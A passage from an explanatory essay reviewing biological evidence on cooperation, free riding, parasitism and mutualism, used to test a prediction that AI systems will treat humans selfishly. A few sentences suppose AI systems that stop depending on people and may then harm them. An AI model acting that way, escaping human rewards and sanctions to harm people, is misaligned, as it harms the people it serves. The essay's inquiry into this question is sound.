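Both populations were small and descended from a few founders, so chance alone could have made some traits more common. Lord and colleagues also found no data on whether the tamer individuals in the selected population were the ones with white patches or curled tails, as expected if tameness and these traits had a common cause. When other biologists proposed a looser definition of the syndrome, Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain size does not rescue domestication syndrome* that the data were still insufficient.

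According to ScienceAlert, the critics don't doubt that Belyaev bred tamer foxes. The selected foxes differ from unselected ones in heritable ways, including the age at which cubs can form social bonds, and gene activity in their brains differs too. These differences suggest that selection changed the foxes' disposition and not only their response to a hand in the cage during testing. Chance is also unlikely to explain a change in the trait Belyaev was selecting for, especially since he began a similar experiment with rats and saw significant changes in their behaviour within 13 generations.

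The foxes' history does change the explanation for how quickly selection worked. Belyaev was selecting on differences that already existed in a fairly friendly population, much as dog breeders start with dogs that already show the behaviour they want. His rats also came from a population that lived close to people. When he tried wild river otters that weren't used to people, few bred in captivity and he gave up. Directly selecting for docility can therefore work quickly, but the foxes and rats are weak evidence that it would work quickly in a population that starts with little docility.

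Tameness in these foxes also wasn't altruism, because a fox that accepted a human hand had a better chance of breeding. The trait benefited both the fox and the people handling it, so Belyaev didn't have to overcome selection for selfish behaviour towards people.

### Gentle lines among rougher ones

Muir's selection for survival and egg production in shared cages made hens less aggressive in those cages, but it didn't make the birds less aggressive in general. In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) compared birds from the selected, control and commercial lines after seven generations of selection. In cages of 12, the selected hens fought and threatened each other less than the control hens, and the commercial hens did so most. But when the researchers staged contests between pairs of birds, hens from the selected and control lines didn't differ, and the selected males were more aggressive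 than the control males and tended to dominate them.

Peaceful behaviour can also be a disadvantage when a line has to live with animals selected differently. Muir says that Newsham Hybrids, a pig-breeding company, used group selection successfully and quickly improved its pigs' wellbeing. The company's new owners then dropped the lines, complaining that the pigs were "a bunch of pacifists" that got beaten up when mixed with others. Farmers often mix pigs from different breeds, so the owners decided that aggressive pigs were better. High-yielding crops have a similar weakness. Weiner says that most would die out within a few generations if they had to compete with weeds without a farmer's help.

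The pigs' new owners had full control over which animals bred, but still selected for aggression because of what happened to gentle pigs on other people's farms. Customers can push breeders to select against aggression when they bear its cost, as egg farmers do when hens kill each other. According to Muir, most egg breeders now use some form of selection that takes the group into account. *Genetic architecture of backfat thickness in laying hens* describes one commercial line whose breeders, like most others, select for survival and behaviour as well as eggs. They keep most of the birds in group cages until the first round of selection, at 64 weeks, then move the chosen hens to individual cages to measure each hen's egg production.

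## Comparisons across genomes, bodies and insect colonies

Experimenters and breeders control the conditions under which they select, so their results can't show how selection works when nobody controls the conditions. To study that, biologists place living species on a family tree, mark which ones have a cooperative trait such as sterile workers, and infer which traits their extinct ancestors had. They can then ask what conditions were present when cooperation first evolved.

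Comparisons across species need an evolutionary tree because related species aren't independent evidence. The roughly 12,000 species of ants inherited colony life from one common ancestor, so they count as a single origin. A comparison of hundreds of species may therefore rest on a dozen independent cases. Such comparisons are also observational, so when two traits often occur together, a third may be responsible for both.

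The most important comparisons concern the major transitions, in which individuals that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into genomes, cells into bodies, and some insects into colonies. *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) counts about eight such transitions. Most cooperative groups have never made one, and *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) treats the transitions as a small number of special cases. The transitions are a demanding test of the claim that selection favours selfishness, because a part can often leave more copies of itself in ways that harm the whole.

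### Genes that break fair inheritance

Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one at random to each offspring. A gene therefore usually gets into more offspring only if the animal has more offspring. But some stretches of DNA, like the house mouse variants mentioned earlier, get into more than half of the offspring. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines such elements as segments of DNA that enhance their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if the organism gains nothing or is worse off.

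One of the best-studied examples is *Segregation Distorter*, a set of linked genes in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works in males that inherit the distorter from only one parent. The matching chromosome from the other parent usually contains *Responder*, a block of several hundred or more short DNA repeats, and the distorter disrupts the development of sperm that contain this block. The distorter's own chromosome lacks a sensitive version of the block, so sperm carrying the distorter survive. Nearly all of the male's offspring then inherit the distorter, instead of half.

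A simplified example shows how fast such a gene can spread. Suppose it gets into 90% of a carrier's offspring, whether the carrier is male or female, and that carriers have 20% fewer offspring. If an ordinary animal has 10 offspring, each of its gene copies gets into 5 of them on average. A carrier has only 8 offspring, but the distorter gets into 7.2 of them on average, so its frequency rises by about 44% per generation while it is rare. Under an equation in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019), it would go from 1% of gene copies to 49% in 11 generations, and to more than 99% in 16. By then there are almost no other versions of the gene left to displace, so its advantage is gone, but nearly every animal still has 20% fewer offspring.

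The real distorter has not taken over. It occurs in most populations of the fly worldwide, but at a frequency below 10% in each. Chang and colleagues looked for the reason in 90 inbred strains from North Carolina. Only two strains seemed to have become immune by losing the *Responder* block. They then crossed the strains with flies that carried a powerful distorter, which reaches all of a male's offspring when unsuppressed. They counted a strain as having a suppressor if the distorter reached fewer than 90% of the offspring, and 74 of the other 88 strains met that standard. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 52 of 90, but either way more than half of the strains could resist the distorter.

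### The parliament of genes

The biologist Egbert Leigh had proposed a reason to expect such resistance. When a distorter reduces an animal's number of offspring, most of the animal's other genes leave fewer copies and gain nothing. A mutation in any of them that disables the distorter will therefore tend to spread. These genes also far outnumber distorters, so such a mutation is likely to arise in one of them. Leigh called this the "parliament of genes".

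Males with the distorter had more offspring when they also had a suppressor that Chang and colleagues located on the X chromosome. They averaged 225 offspring, compared with 104 for males with the distorter alone.

Scott and West modelled when suppression should succeed against distorters, which are genes that spread by altering some trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. A suppressor spreads if it reduces its carrier's fitness by less than the distortion does. If suppression reduces the number of offspring by 1%, a distorter that reduces it by 0.5% can persist, but one that reduces it by 20% will be suppressed. While a distorter is unsuppressed, selection often favours stronger versions of it, which are then more likely to be suppressed.

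The outcome also depends on how many genes would gain from the distortion. If a share θ of the genome would gain, and distorters and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the distortion will average about θ/(1 − θ) of its full strength over time. In human females, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4% of the total, so the average distortion is about 4% of full strength. If half the genome gained, the formula would give full strength. The parliament of genes therefore protects the organism only because, for most traits, the genes that would gain from distortion are a small minority.

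The model assumes that suppressors do little harm to fitness and arise easily, which Scott and West think is realistic because cells already have machinery for silencing genes. It doesn't cover *Segregation Distorter*, which gains by killing rival sperm rather than by altering a trait, so the fly study doesn't test the model. Suppressors of the distorter are also frequent in a Texas fly population that has no distorter, so some may have spread for other reasons. The distorter probably also stays rare partly because it harms its carriers.

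*Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) reports that selfish genetic elements, which biologists once regarded as oddities, are widespread across the tree of life. Suppression doesn't always eliminate them. *Ancient gene drives* describes elements that have persisted at stable frequencies, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years, without taking over. But a kind of gene can occur in many species and still make up a small part of each genome. For most genes, inheritance is fair enough that biologists can predict animal behaviour quite well by assuming that each animal acts to maximise its own fitness.

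### Bodies that grow from one cell

Cells that form a group by staying together after they divide are normally clones, so their relatedness is 1. By Hamilton's rule, a cell in such a group can evolve to give up its own reproduction whenever the others gain more offspring than it loses. Cells can also form a group by gathering from different places, as slime moulds do, but then unrelated cells can join.

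Fisher and colleagues compared these two ways of forming a group across 168 species. They asked which lineages had become obligately multicellular, meaning they can complete their life cycle only as a multicellular organism. A mouse is obligately multicellular, but a slime mould isn't, because its cells can live alone for many generations.

| | Cells stay together | Cells gather |
|---|---|---|
| Species in the study | 149 | 19 |
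| Independent lineages | 12 | 5 |
| Lineages that became obligately multicellular | 9 | 0 |

If the nine transitions had fallen at random among the 17 lineages, all nine would have been in the first column only about 0.9% of the time. Using a more careful test that accounts for the family tree, Fisher and colleagues also found a clear association. Species whose cells stay together also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells, the equivalent of worker ants. They had more cells overall, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

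Three of the 12 lineages in the first column never became obligately multicellular, so being clones isn't enough, and living as a group must also have some advantage. The study inferred relatedness from how groups form and didn't measure it. Groups that form by gathering can be almost clonal, as wild slime moulds usually are. Growing from a single cell may also make it easier to coordinate different types of cell. Fisher and colleagues regard this as part of the mechanism, not a rival explanation, but it could still be one reason the gathering lineages went no further.

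The slime mould experiments described earlier strengthen the case for relatedness, because the researchers controlled relatedness and saw cooperation decay when it was low. Driscoll and Travisano (2017), in *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, saw a similar weakness when yeast evolved multicellularity in the laboratory, where clusters that joined with non-relatives let single cells free-ride. However, *Group-selection via aggregative propagule-formation enables cooperative multicellularity* describes a simulation in which groups that form by aggregation sustain cooperation.

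### Cancer as free riding

Even a body that grows from one cell doesn't stay perfectly clonal, because cells mutate as they divide. A mutant that ignores the signals to stop dividing will leave more descendants in the body than its neighbours, while using oxygen and nutrients that other cells supply. After thirty doublings it will have become about a billion cells, or roughly a gram of tumour. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold here, so cancer is natural selection within the body, favouring cells that free ride on others.

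But with rare exceptions, such as a tumour that spreads between dogs when they mate, cancer cells die with the body they grew in. The next generation starts from a fertilised egg, and selection among bodies has favoured defences against cancer, including genes that halt a damaged cell or make it destroy itself, and immune cells that kill abnormal ones. These defences work best during an animal's reproductive years. Selection on them weakens later in life, because a tumour that appears after an animal has stopped reproducing and caring for young hardly affects its fitness. This helps explain why most human cancers occur at older ages.

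### Monogamy and the first insect colonies

A species is eusocial if some individuals specialise in helping others reproduce, as in ants and honeybees. Kin selection is the usual explanation, but the biologist E. O. Wilson proposed that relatedness was a consequence of colony life and not its cause. In his view, insects first formed groups because living alone was too dangerous, and the groups came to consist of relatives because the young didn't move far.

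The two explanations make different predictions about mating. If relatedness was the cause, the first colonies should have had queens that mated once. When a queen mates with only one male, her offspring are on average as closely related to one another as to their own young, so a daughter who stays to help passes on more copies of her genes if she can raise even slightly more siblings than young of her own. If the queen mates with two males, the daughter has to raise a third more siblings to break even, and with ten males about 80% more.

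Hughes and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, used mating records for 267 species of bees, wasps and ants to test whether queens were monogamous when eusociality evolved. Eusociality evolved nine times in these insects, and the researchers had data for eight of those origins. In all eight, the ancestral queens had most probably mated with a single male.

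The strength of this evidence depends on how common single mating was among other insects. Wilson told Scientific American, for its article *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, that the study lacked data on many lineages that never became eusocial. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* (2015) adds that if most ancestral species mated once anyway, it is unsurprising that the ancestors of eusocial species did too. For example, if 90% of ancestral lineages mated once, the chance that eight random ones all did so is 43%, compared with 0.4% if only half mated once.

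The true share of singly mated lineages was probably high. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, defends the monogamy explanation partly on the grounds that no study has found multiple mating to be more than a rare exception in several groups of bees and wasps. This is a good reply to models in which eusociality begins with multiply mated queens, but it also makes the eight singly mated ancestors less informative, because single mating would have been common anyway.

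Hughes and colleagues' other test avoids this problem because it compares eusocial species with one another. It compares species whose workers can still mate and found a colony with species whose workers have permanently lost that ability. By the study's measure, queens mated with more than two males only in species whose workers had lost it. The relatedness explanation predicts this, since workers that could still leave would have had less reason to stay once relatedness fell. The study can't show whether single mating came before eusociality or evolved along with it.

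Theorists also disagree about how much monogamy helps. Nonacs (2011), in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, ran simulations in which helping often spread faster when females mated with several males, because a more varied brood was more likely to include at least one helper. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, reworked a different model that had found no consistent effect of monogamy, allowing for genes that make only some workers sterile. They concluded that monogamy does promote sterility. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025), which uses data from a paper wasp, falls between these views. Fast enough colony growth could in principle overcome the disadvantage of multiple mating, but at the growth rate observed in that wasp,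 eusociality could have begun only with single mating. High relatedness therefore probably made the transition much easier without being strictly necessary.

### Workers that police each other

Relatedness can't explain how cooperative some modern colonies are. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so the workers' average relatedness is only 0.3, yet fewer than one worker in a thousand lays eggs.

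Worker bees, wasps and ants can often lay eggs without mating, and these eggs develop into males. A worker is more closely related to her sons than to her brothers, so selection favors laying. But as more workers lay, each has a smaller chance of getting a son raised, and fewer workers are left to raise the brood. Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, show that in a large colony where nothing stops the workers from laying, these effects balance when the share of laying workers is (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the relatedness between workers.

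| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness between workers | Predicted share of workers laying eggs | Worker's relatedness to another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 54% | 0.15 |

The honeybee figure is more than 500 times the observed one, mainly because workers find and eat the eggs that other workers lay. A worker that lays eggs therefore loses working time and seldom gets a son in return, so selection favours workers that don't lay.

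The last column of the table suggests why workers would police one another. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25 however often the queen mates. If the queen has mated with more than two males, the workers are more closely related to her sons than to one another's, and a worker who eats another worker's egg makes room for a closer relative. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males where the workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they weren't. But policing also occurs in some species whose queens mate once, such as the European hornet. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, stress that policing also benefits the colony, which works better when workers don't compete to reproduce.

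Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared nine wasp species and the honeybee. The more effectively a species policed its workers by killing their eggs, the fewer workers laid any. The study also covered colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops and the workers raise a last batch of males before the colony dies out. About 40% of honeybee workers lay eggs in such colonies. Without a queen, more closely related workers laid less often, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In colonies with a queen, by contrast, fewer workers laid eggs in species whose workers were less closely related, because policing was more effective in those species.

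The comparison covers only ten species, so other differences between them could affect the result. A colony without a queen is also dying, so it differs from other colonies in more than policing. But a second kind of evidence supports the same conclusion. A honeybee larva becomes a queen only if the workers feed it enough, and about 0.01% of female larvae become queens. The stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* raise queens and workers in identical sealed cells, so the workers can't control which larvae become queens. Up to 20% of the females then develop into queens, as the theory predicts when larvae determine their own caste. The colony needs one or two new queens a year, and the workers kill the rest.

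Policing reduces free riding but doesn't end the conflict behind it, and it also creates selection for ways to evade it. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other workers don't remove, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Some stingless bees develop into miniature queens in cells meant for workers, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, who would otherwise eat their eggs.

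Ratnieks and Wenseleers call altruism under policing "enforced" and altruism without it "voluntary", but neither word describes a motive. Most honeybee workers don't lay eggs because selection, over many generations, has produced workers whose ovaries seldom develop while there is a queen, not because they expect punishment. If policing disappeared, later generations would probably keep that tendency for some time, but selection would no longer maintain it.

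### Survivors and failures

Genomes, bodies and insect colonies can support either view, depending on what "default" means. Distorters, tumours and egg-laying workers show that free riders keep appearing even where cooperation is closest. Cooperation is still the most common behaviour, since most genes are inherited fairly, most cells stop dividing when they should, and more than 99.9% of honeybee workers cooperate. The case for selfishness is stronger if "default" means what happens without enforcement, because two in five honeybee workers then lay eggs.

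Both views, however, rest on groups that survived. A cluster of cells that free riders destroyed a billion years ago would almost never have left a fossil or a descendant. If a thousand lineages had begun to live in groups and all but ten had collapsed, biologists today would find ten examples of successful cooperation and little sign of the rest. Cooperative cells and genes are common now partly because they built large, long-lived bodies that multiplied. Their abundance doesn't show how often new groups of formerly independent units become cooperative, which we would need to know to judge the prospects of a new kind of group, such as one that combined people and AI systems.

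Counts of how often multicellularity evolved give a rough indication. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (2023) reports more than 50 origins of multicellularity, but Fisher and colleagues count only five of complex multicellularity: animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae. Many of the other lineages still live as simple groups, so cooperation often lasts without producing complex organisms. Outright failure is easiest to see in the laboratory, where every line of bacterial mats died out in the first trial described earlier.

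This bias affects comparisons between conditions less than it affects counts of successes. Fisher and colleagues found that none of five gathering lineages had become obligately multicellular, but some gathering lineages may have done so and then died out. Even then, lasting cooperation would still be associated with high relatedness.

Among genes, the cases that biologists miss are mostly selfish ones. A distorter that has spread to every member of a species has no rival versions left to displace, and one that a suppressor has eliminated leaves no trace except perhaps the suppressor. An ordinary cross within the species would show fair inheritance in both cases, so the distorters biologists can detect today are probably a small fraction of those that have existed.

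## Parasites and partners of other species

Cells in a body and bees in a hive help members of their own species. The prediction about AI, by contrast, is that species that treat other species selfishly usually have an advantage over species that treat them altruistically.

Taken literally, this prediction is almost certainly true. A bee never carries a clover plant's gene variant for making nectar, so relatedness between the species is zero and, by Hamilton's rule, altruism that benefits only another species will die out. Clover still makes nectar because the bees that come for it carry pollen to other clover. Nectar benefits both species, so it doesn't contradict the prediction as worded, but it shows that a species can do well by helping another. The important question for people is when selection favours that kind of help over exploitation.

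Suppose a helper loses c, its partner gains b, and a fraction f of the partner's gain comes back to the helper or its relatives. Selection then favors helping if fb > c. If b is 3 and c is 1, more than a third of the gain has to come back.

*Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* (Sachs, Skophammer and Regus, 2011) describes three ways in which helping another species can benefit the helper. First, the help can be a by-product of something the helper already does for itself. For example, bacteria that live on fungus-growing ants release antibiotics that harm the bacteria's competitors and also protect the ants' fungus gardens. Second, the partners can stay together so long that each depends on how well the other does, as when an animal passes its bacteria on to its offspring. Third, one partner can choose among individuals of the other species, rewarding those that help and penalising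 the rest.

### When exploitation pays

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds. The cuckoo chick usually hatches first and pushes the host's eggs out, so the host loses its whole brood and spends weeks feeding the intruder. The cuckoo gains nothing if its host does well later, so f is zero. A chick that spared the host's young would have to share its food and would get nothing in return. Roughly 1% of bird species reproduce solely by laying their eggs in other birds' nests.

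The lancet liver fluke drives ants up blades of grass, where grazing animals swallow them. It exploits its hosts but seems to be altruistic towards its own kind. One larva settles in the ant's brain and can't infect the grazing animal, while the larvae in the ant's abdomen, many of which are probably its clones, can infect that animal.

By common estimates, about 40% of known animal species are parasites. Weinstein and Kuris (2016) counted at least 223 separate origins of parasitism among animals. Bacteria, too, seem usually to start living on other organisms as parasites. Sachs and colleagues inferred from a family tree of 350 bacterial species that free-living bacteria had begun to live in or on plants, animals and other hosts at least 42 times. They started as parasites in 32 of these cases and as partners in nine, and one case was unclear.

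These counts are good evidence that exploitation is common between species and often evolves first, but they don't show that selfish species displace helpful ones. A cuckoo can't replace the warblers, because it needs them to raise its young. Selection on a parasite acts mostly among its variants, which differ in how much they harm their hosts, so the parasite can become more or less harmful over time.

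### Inheritance and infection

A parasite can spread by infecting new hosts or by passing from a host to its offspring. Suppose a mutant virus makes ten times as many particles per cell as the normal virus but slows its host, a bacterium, so that the host divides 8 times in a day instead of 10. If the virus passes only from parent cells to daughter cells, the mutant leaves fewer descendants, because one infected cell becomes 256 in a day, compared with 1,024 for the normal virus. The mutant has the advantage if the virus has to infect new hosts after that day, because it has 2.5 times as many particles in total.

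Bull, Molineux and Rice tested this in 1991 using a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. When the virus could pass only from parent to daughter cells, selection favoured viruses that did less harm. National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends* reports that the viruses in Bull's experiments became much milder within a few dozen generations. In *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off* (1999), Messenger, Molineux and Bull made every virus alternate between inheritance and infection, with periods of inheritance eight times as long in one treatment as in the other. The viruses with shorter periods of inheritance, which had to infect new hosts more often, evolved to make more particles and do more harm.

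A similar change seems to have happened outside the laboratory. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that passes from mothers to their offspring, lives inside the cells of up to 70% of insect species (Miller 2013, *Bugs in Transition*). In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, it spreads partly because most of an uninfected female's eggs fail to hatch if she mates with an infected male, while infected females can mate with any male without this loss. One strain spread more than 700 km north through California within a decade, even though infected females laid 15–20% fewer eggs in laboratory tests.

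For *From Parasite to Mutualist* (2007), Weeks, Turelli and colleagues collected new flies and used an antibiotic to cure some flies from each family line. In flies collected in 2004, infected females laid about 10% more eggs than cured ones, whereas in the older tests they had laid about 19% fewer. To find out whether the fly or the bacterium had changed, they bred flies that combined the bacteria of a 1988 line with the nuclear genes of a 2004 line, and the reverse. Egg number depended on a fly's bacteria, not its nuclear genes, so the bacterium had evolved.

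Such a change could happen quickly because a bacterium inherited through females spreads whenever its host has more daughters. Weeks and colleagues estimate that the helpful variants had an advantage of about 5% per generation in the wild. At that rate, a variant would go from one in a thousand to half of all infections in about 142 generations, fewer than the roughly 200 generations the flies had in the period studied.

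The evidence for a benefit in the wild is weaker. Carrington, Lipkowitz and colleagues (2011), in *A Re-Examination of Wolbachia-Induced Cytoplasmic Incompatibility in California Drosophila simulans*, counted the eggs of females caught in 2008. Infected females laid 0.98 times as many eggs as uninfected ones (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.15). Only 37 of the females were uninfected, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The harm in the wild was also smaller to begin with, about 8% in the late 1980s. It is therefore safer to say that the bacterium stopped reducing its host's egg production than that it became a partner.

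The sabotage also continued in Weeks and colleagues' tests, where about 92% of the eggs died when young infected males mated with uninfected females. Selection did not directly favor reducing these deaths, because the females that lose eggs don't carry the bacterium. An inherited parasite benefits when its own host reproduces, but not when other members of the host's species do.

Inheritance can't prevent harmful mutations either. Chrostek and Teixeira (2015), in *Mutualism Breakdown by Amplification of Wolbachia Genes*, traced the harm done by one *Wolbachia* variant to extra copies of a stretch of eight genes, which make the bacteria multiply so much that they shorten the fly's life. But when something threatens the hosts, inheritance helps useful bacteria spread. Faria, Martins and colleagues (2016), in *Drosophila Adaptation to Viral Infection through Defensive Symbiont Evolution*, bred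 from flies that survived a virus, and particular *Wolbachia* variants took over because the survivors passed them on.

Spreading by infection doesn't always make a parasite's relationship with its host more harmful. In *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016) began with a phage that sped up its host's growth. After 20 rounds, infected bacteria grew fastest in the treatments where the virus could spread both by inheritance and by infecting newly added cells. But the viruses from these treatments no longer helped the original bacteria, so the bacteria may have adapted to their viruses without the viruses becoming more helpful in general. In the treatment without new hosts, the researchers could no longer recover the virus from 15 of the 18 populations.

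### Why parasites need not become mild

Selection can favour a parasite that kills its host, even though the parasite loses its home, if it infects enough other hosts first. Suppose that one strain of a rabbit virus infects one new rabbit a day and kills its host in 10 days, so it infects 10 rabbits in all. A less deadly strain infects 0.8 rabbits a day for 25 days, or 20 in all. A mild strain infects 0.2 rabbits a day for the 40 days until its host recovers, or 8 in all. Selection favours the middle strain, even if it kills most of the rabbits it infects.

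Something close to this happened in Australia, where the government released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of infected rabbits, usually in less than two weeks. Mosquitoes carry the virus from sores on the skin of sick rabbits. A rabbit that dies quickly therefore infects few others, and so does one with a very mild infection, because its skin contains too little virus. Within a few years, the most common strains killed about 70–95% of the rabbits they infected, in around three or four weeks. The rabbits then evolved resistance, and the virus evolved in response. When researchers gave strains from the 1990s to laboratory rabbits, which had no resistance, some strains were about as lethal as the original.

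Competition between parasites inside a host can make them even more harmful, which Frank (1994) describes as a side effect in *Kin selection and virulence in the evolution of protocells and parasites*. If several strains share a host, a strain that holds back leaves more of the host to its rivals, and the host may die just as soon. Close relatives gain more from restraint, but they may also cooperate better at exploiting the host, like the iron-gathering bacteria described earlier.

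### Partners that reward and punish

Most partnerships between bacteria and their hosts seem to persist without parents passing the bacteria to their offspring. In *Evolutionary origins and diversification of proteobacterial mutualists*, Sachs, Skophammer and colleagues (2013) found that partnerships with hosts evolved 38 times in one large group of bacteria. For 29 of these origins, they found no evidence that any of the descendant species they studied passes from parent hosts to offspring. Hosts that pick up their bacteria from the environment may acquire several strains at once, which gives free riders an opportunity.

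Soybeans and other legumes grow nodules on their roots that house bacteria called rhizobia. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. A strain that didn't convert nitrogen could use the energy it saved to multiply. To see how soybeans would respond to such a strain, Kiers and colleagues (2003) replaced the air around normal, cooperative bacteria with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained almost no nitrogen. Both treatments used the same strain, so differences in the bacteria's ability to grow couldn't explain the result.

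The bacteria that couldn't supply nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that could. This held whether the researchers treated whole plants, half of a root system or single nodules. Measurements suggested that the plants were reducing the oxygen supply to unproductive nodules. With a penalty of this size, a strain gains from free riding only if not making nitrogen would otherwise more than double its reproduction.

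Biologists disagree about whether to call this punishment. A part of the root that gets no nitrogen might grow less and feed its bacteria less, without any special mechanism for penalising them. Free riders do worse under either explanation, as long as the plant can treat them separately. A free rider that shares a nodule with a productive strain may escape much of the penalty.

Sachs and colleagues looked at where hosts keep their bacteria. Many hosts have separate compartments that could let them favour the better strains. Among 124 species of stinkbug, a partnership with *Burkholderia* bacteria has evolved only in species with small pockets in the gut, though not in all of those. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that hosts need to keep strains apart before they can choose among them. People choose among domesticated animals in much the same way.

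In other partnerships, both sides can choose between partners. Most land plants trade sugars for phosphorus and other nutrients with fungi that live in their roots. Kiers and colleagues (2011) grew a small relative of alfalfa with several species of fungus and found that the plant sent more carbon to the fungi that supplied more phosphorus. They then varied how much sugar different roots could offer a fungus, and the fungus sent more phosphorus to the roots that offered more. Because each side can shift its trade to a better partner, neither can easily force the other to accept a bad rate of exchange.

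### Whether partnerships tend to collapse

Many biologists nevertheless expect partnerships to be fragile. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* calls their breakdown "ever likely", because selection favours partners that invest as little as possible. Experiments also show that a species can help its partner in one environment and harm it in another. Frederickson (2017), in *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown*, replied that these differences between environments don't show that partnerships evolve into parasitism.

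Part of the disagreement concerns what counts as a free rider. A bacterium that supplies little nitrogen may just be a poor partner that also grows badly. According to MSUToday's *It's not cheating unless a species gets hurt*, a group of biologists that included Frederickson proposed a stricter test. A free rider must have higher fitness than its population's average and must reduce its partner's fitness below the average for the partner's population. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015), the group's review of the evidence, found many reports of poor partners but very little fitness data showing that any passed this test.

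Biologists have also found few cases of partners evolving into parasites. Sachs, Skophammer and Regus inferred 72 changes of lifestyle on their tree of bacteria, only one of them from partnership to parasitism. Their sample was sparse and included only species with sequenced genomes. The 2013 study covered 405 species and inferred 25 changes from parasitism to partnership, but only two in the other direction. In those two cases, the bacteria seem to have acquired genes for causing disease from other bacteria.

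The study is good evidence that partners seldom become parasites, but its counts of 25 and two are weaker evidence that parasites become partners more readily than partners become parasites. It classed 148 species as parasites and 62 as partners, so parasites probably had more opportunities to change. It also counted bacteria with a neutral effect on their hosts as partners. Other methods of reconstructing evolutionary history put the number of partners that became parasites at up to seven. When Sachs and colleagues modelled the rates of change, a model with equal rates in both directions didn't fit the data significantly worse than one with different rates.

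Partnerships can also end because the partners die out. Sachs and colleagues estimated that lineages of bacterial partners go extinct faster than they split into new species, so partnership may be common mainly because new lineages keep evolving it. Extinction rates are hard to estimate from living species. Some partners may also have become parasites and then died out without leaving a trace, a possibility raised in the 2011 study. But there is little evidence that partners usually become parasites.

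### Partners that stop needing each other

Bacterial partners seem more likely to leave their hosts than to become parasites. Sachs, Skophammer and Regus examined 14 partnerships. In seven, the bacteria could live outside the host or pick up new hosts from the environment, and in four of these some lineages had gone back to living on their own. In the other seven, the bacteria passed from parent to offspring and had little or no life outside the host, and these partnerships showed no sign of breaking down. Bacteria that live this way gradually lose the genes they would need to survive alone, which makes the partnership safer for the host but prevents the bacteria from leaving.

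Bacteria that can live without a host face selection both inside and outside it. *Evolutionary Instability of Symbiotic Function in Bradyrhizobium japonicum* explains that adapting to life in the soil can make rhizobia worse at living with plants, and that partners acquired from the environment often lose the ability to form partnerships. Dependence can also decline because conditions change. Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile (2016), in *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms*, combined the results of many experiments in which plants or algae received extra nutrients. The plants and algae usually benefited, at the expense of the fungi, corals or other partners that had been supplying them.

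Even partners that can't survive alone may evolve the ability to do so. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes an experiment on two kinds of bacteria that each needed an amino acid from the other. Under environmental stress, some bacteria evolved to live without their partner, and the exchange broke down. While the two kinds depended on each other, neither could survive stress that killed the other, so bacteria that became independent were more likely to survive.

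Rewards and sanctions work only while a partner needs what the other supplies. A soybean plant can penalise rhizobia because they live on its sugar, and a fungus can influence how a plant treats it because the plant needs phosphorus. A partner that can get the same things elsewhere loses little when the other withholds them, so it matters how long AI systems will depend on people. Independence alone doesn't make a former partner harmful. Rhizobia that return to the soil, for example, just stop supplying nitrogen. But if a species no longer needs its partner and still competes with it for space or food, rewards and sanctions no longer discourage it from harming that partner.

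## Field studies and experiments on human cultures

People often help strangers they will never meet again. Richerson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* that people also live in large groups made up mostly of non-relatives. Relatedness can't explain this, and neither can the kind of sanction a soybean plant applies to its bacteria, since a stranger who moves on is hard to punish. One proposed explanation is that people inherit norms as well as genes, and that selection between groups works better on norms than on genes.

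### How culture differs from genetic inheritance

A child gets its genes from two parents at conception and keeps them for life, but it picks up norms from parents, teachers, friends and famous strangers, and can later drop one norm for another. People also choose whom to copy, often those who seem successful, and sometimes change a norm deliberately, as when elders negotiate a truce. Lewontin's three conditions still hold, but a norm's fitness depends on how many people take it up, not on how many children they have, so a norm of celibacy can spread among priests for centuries.

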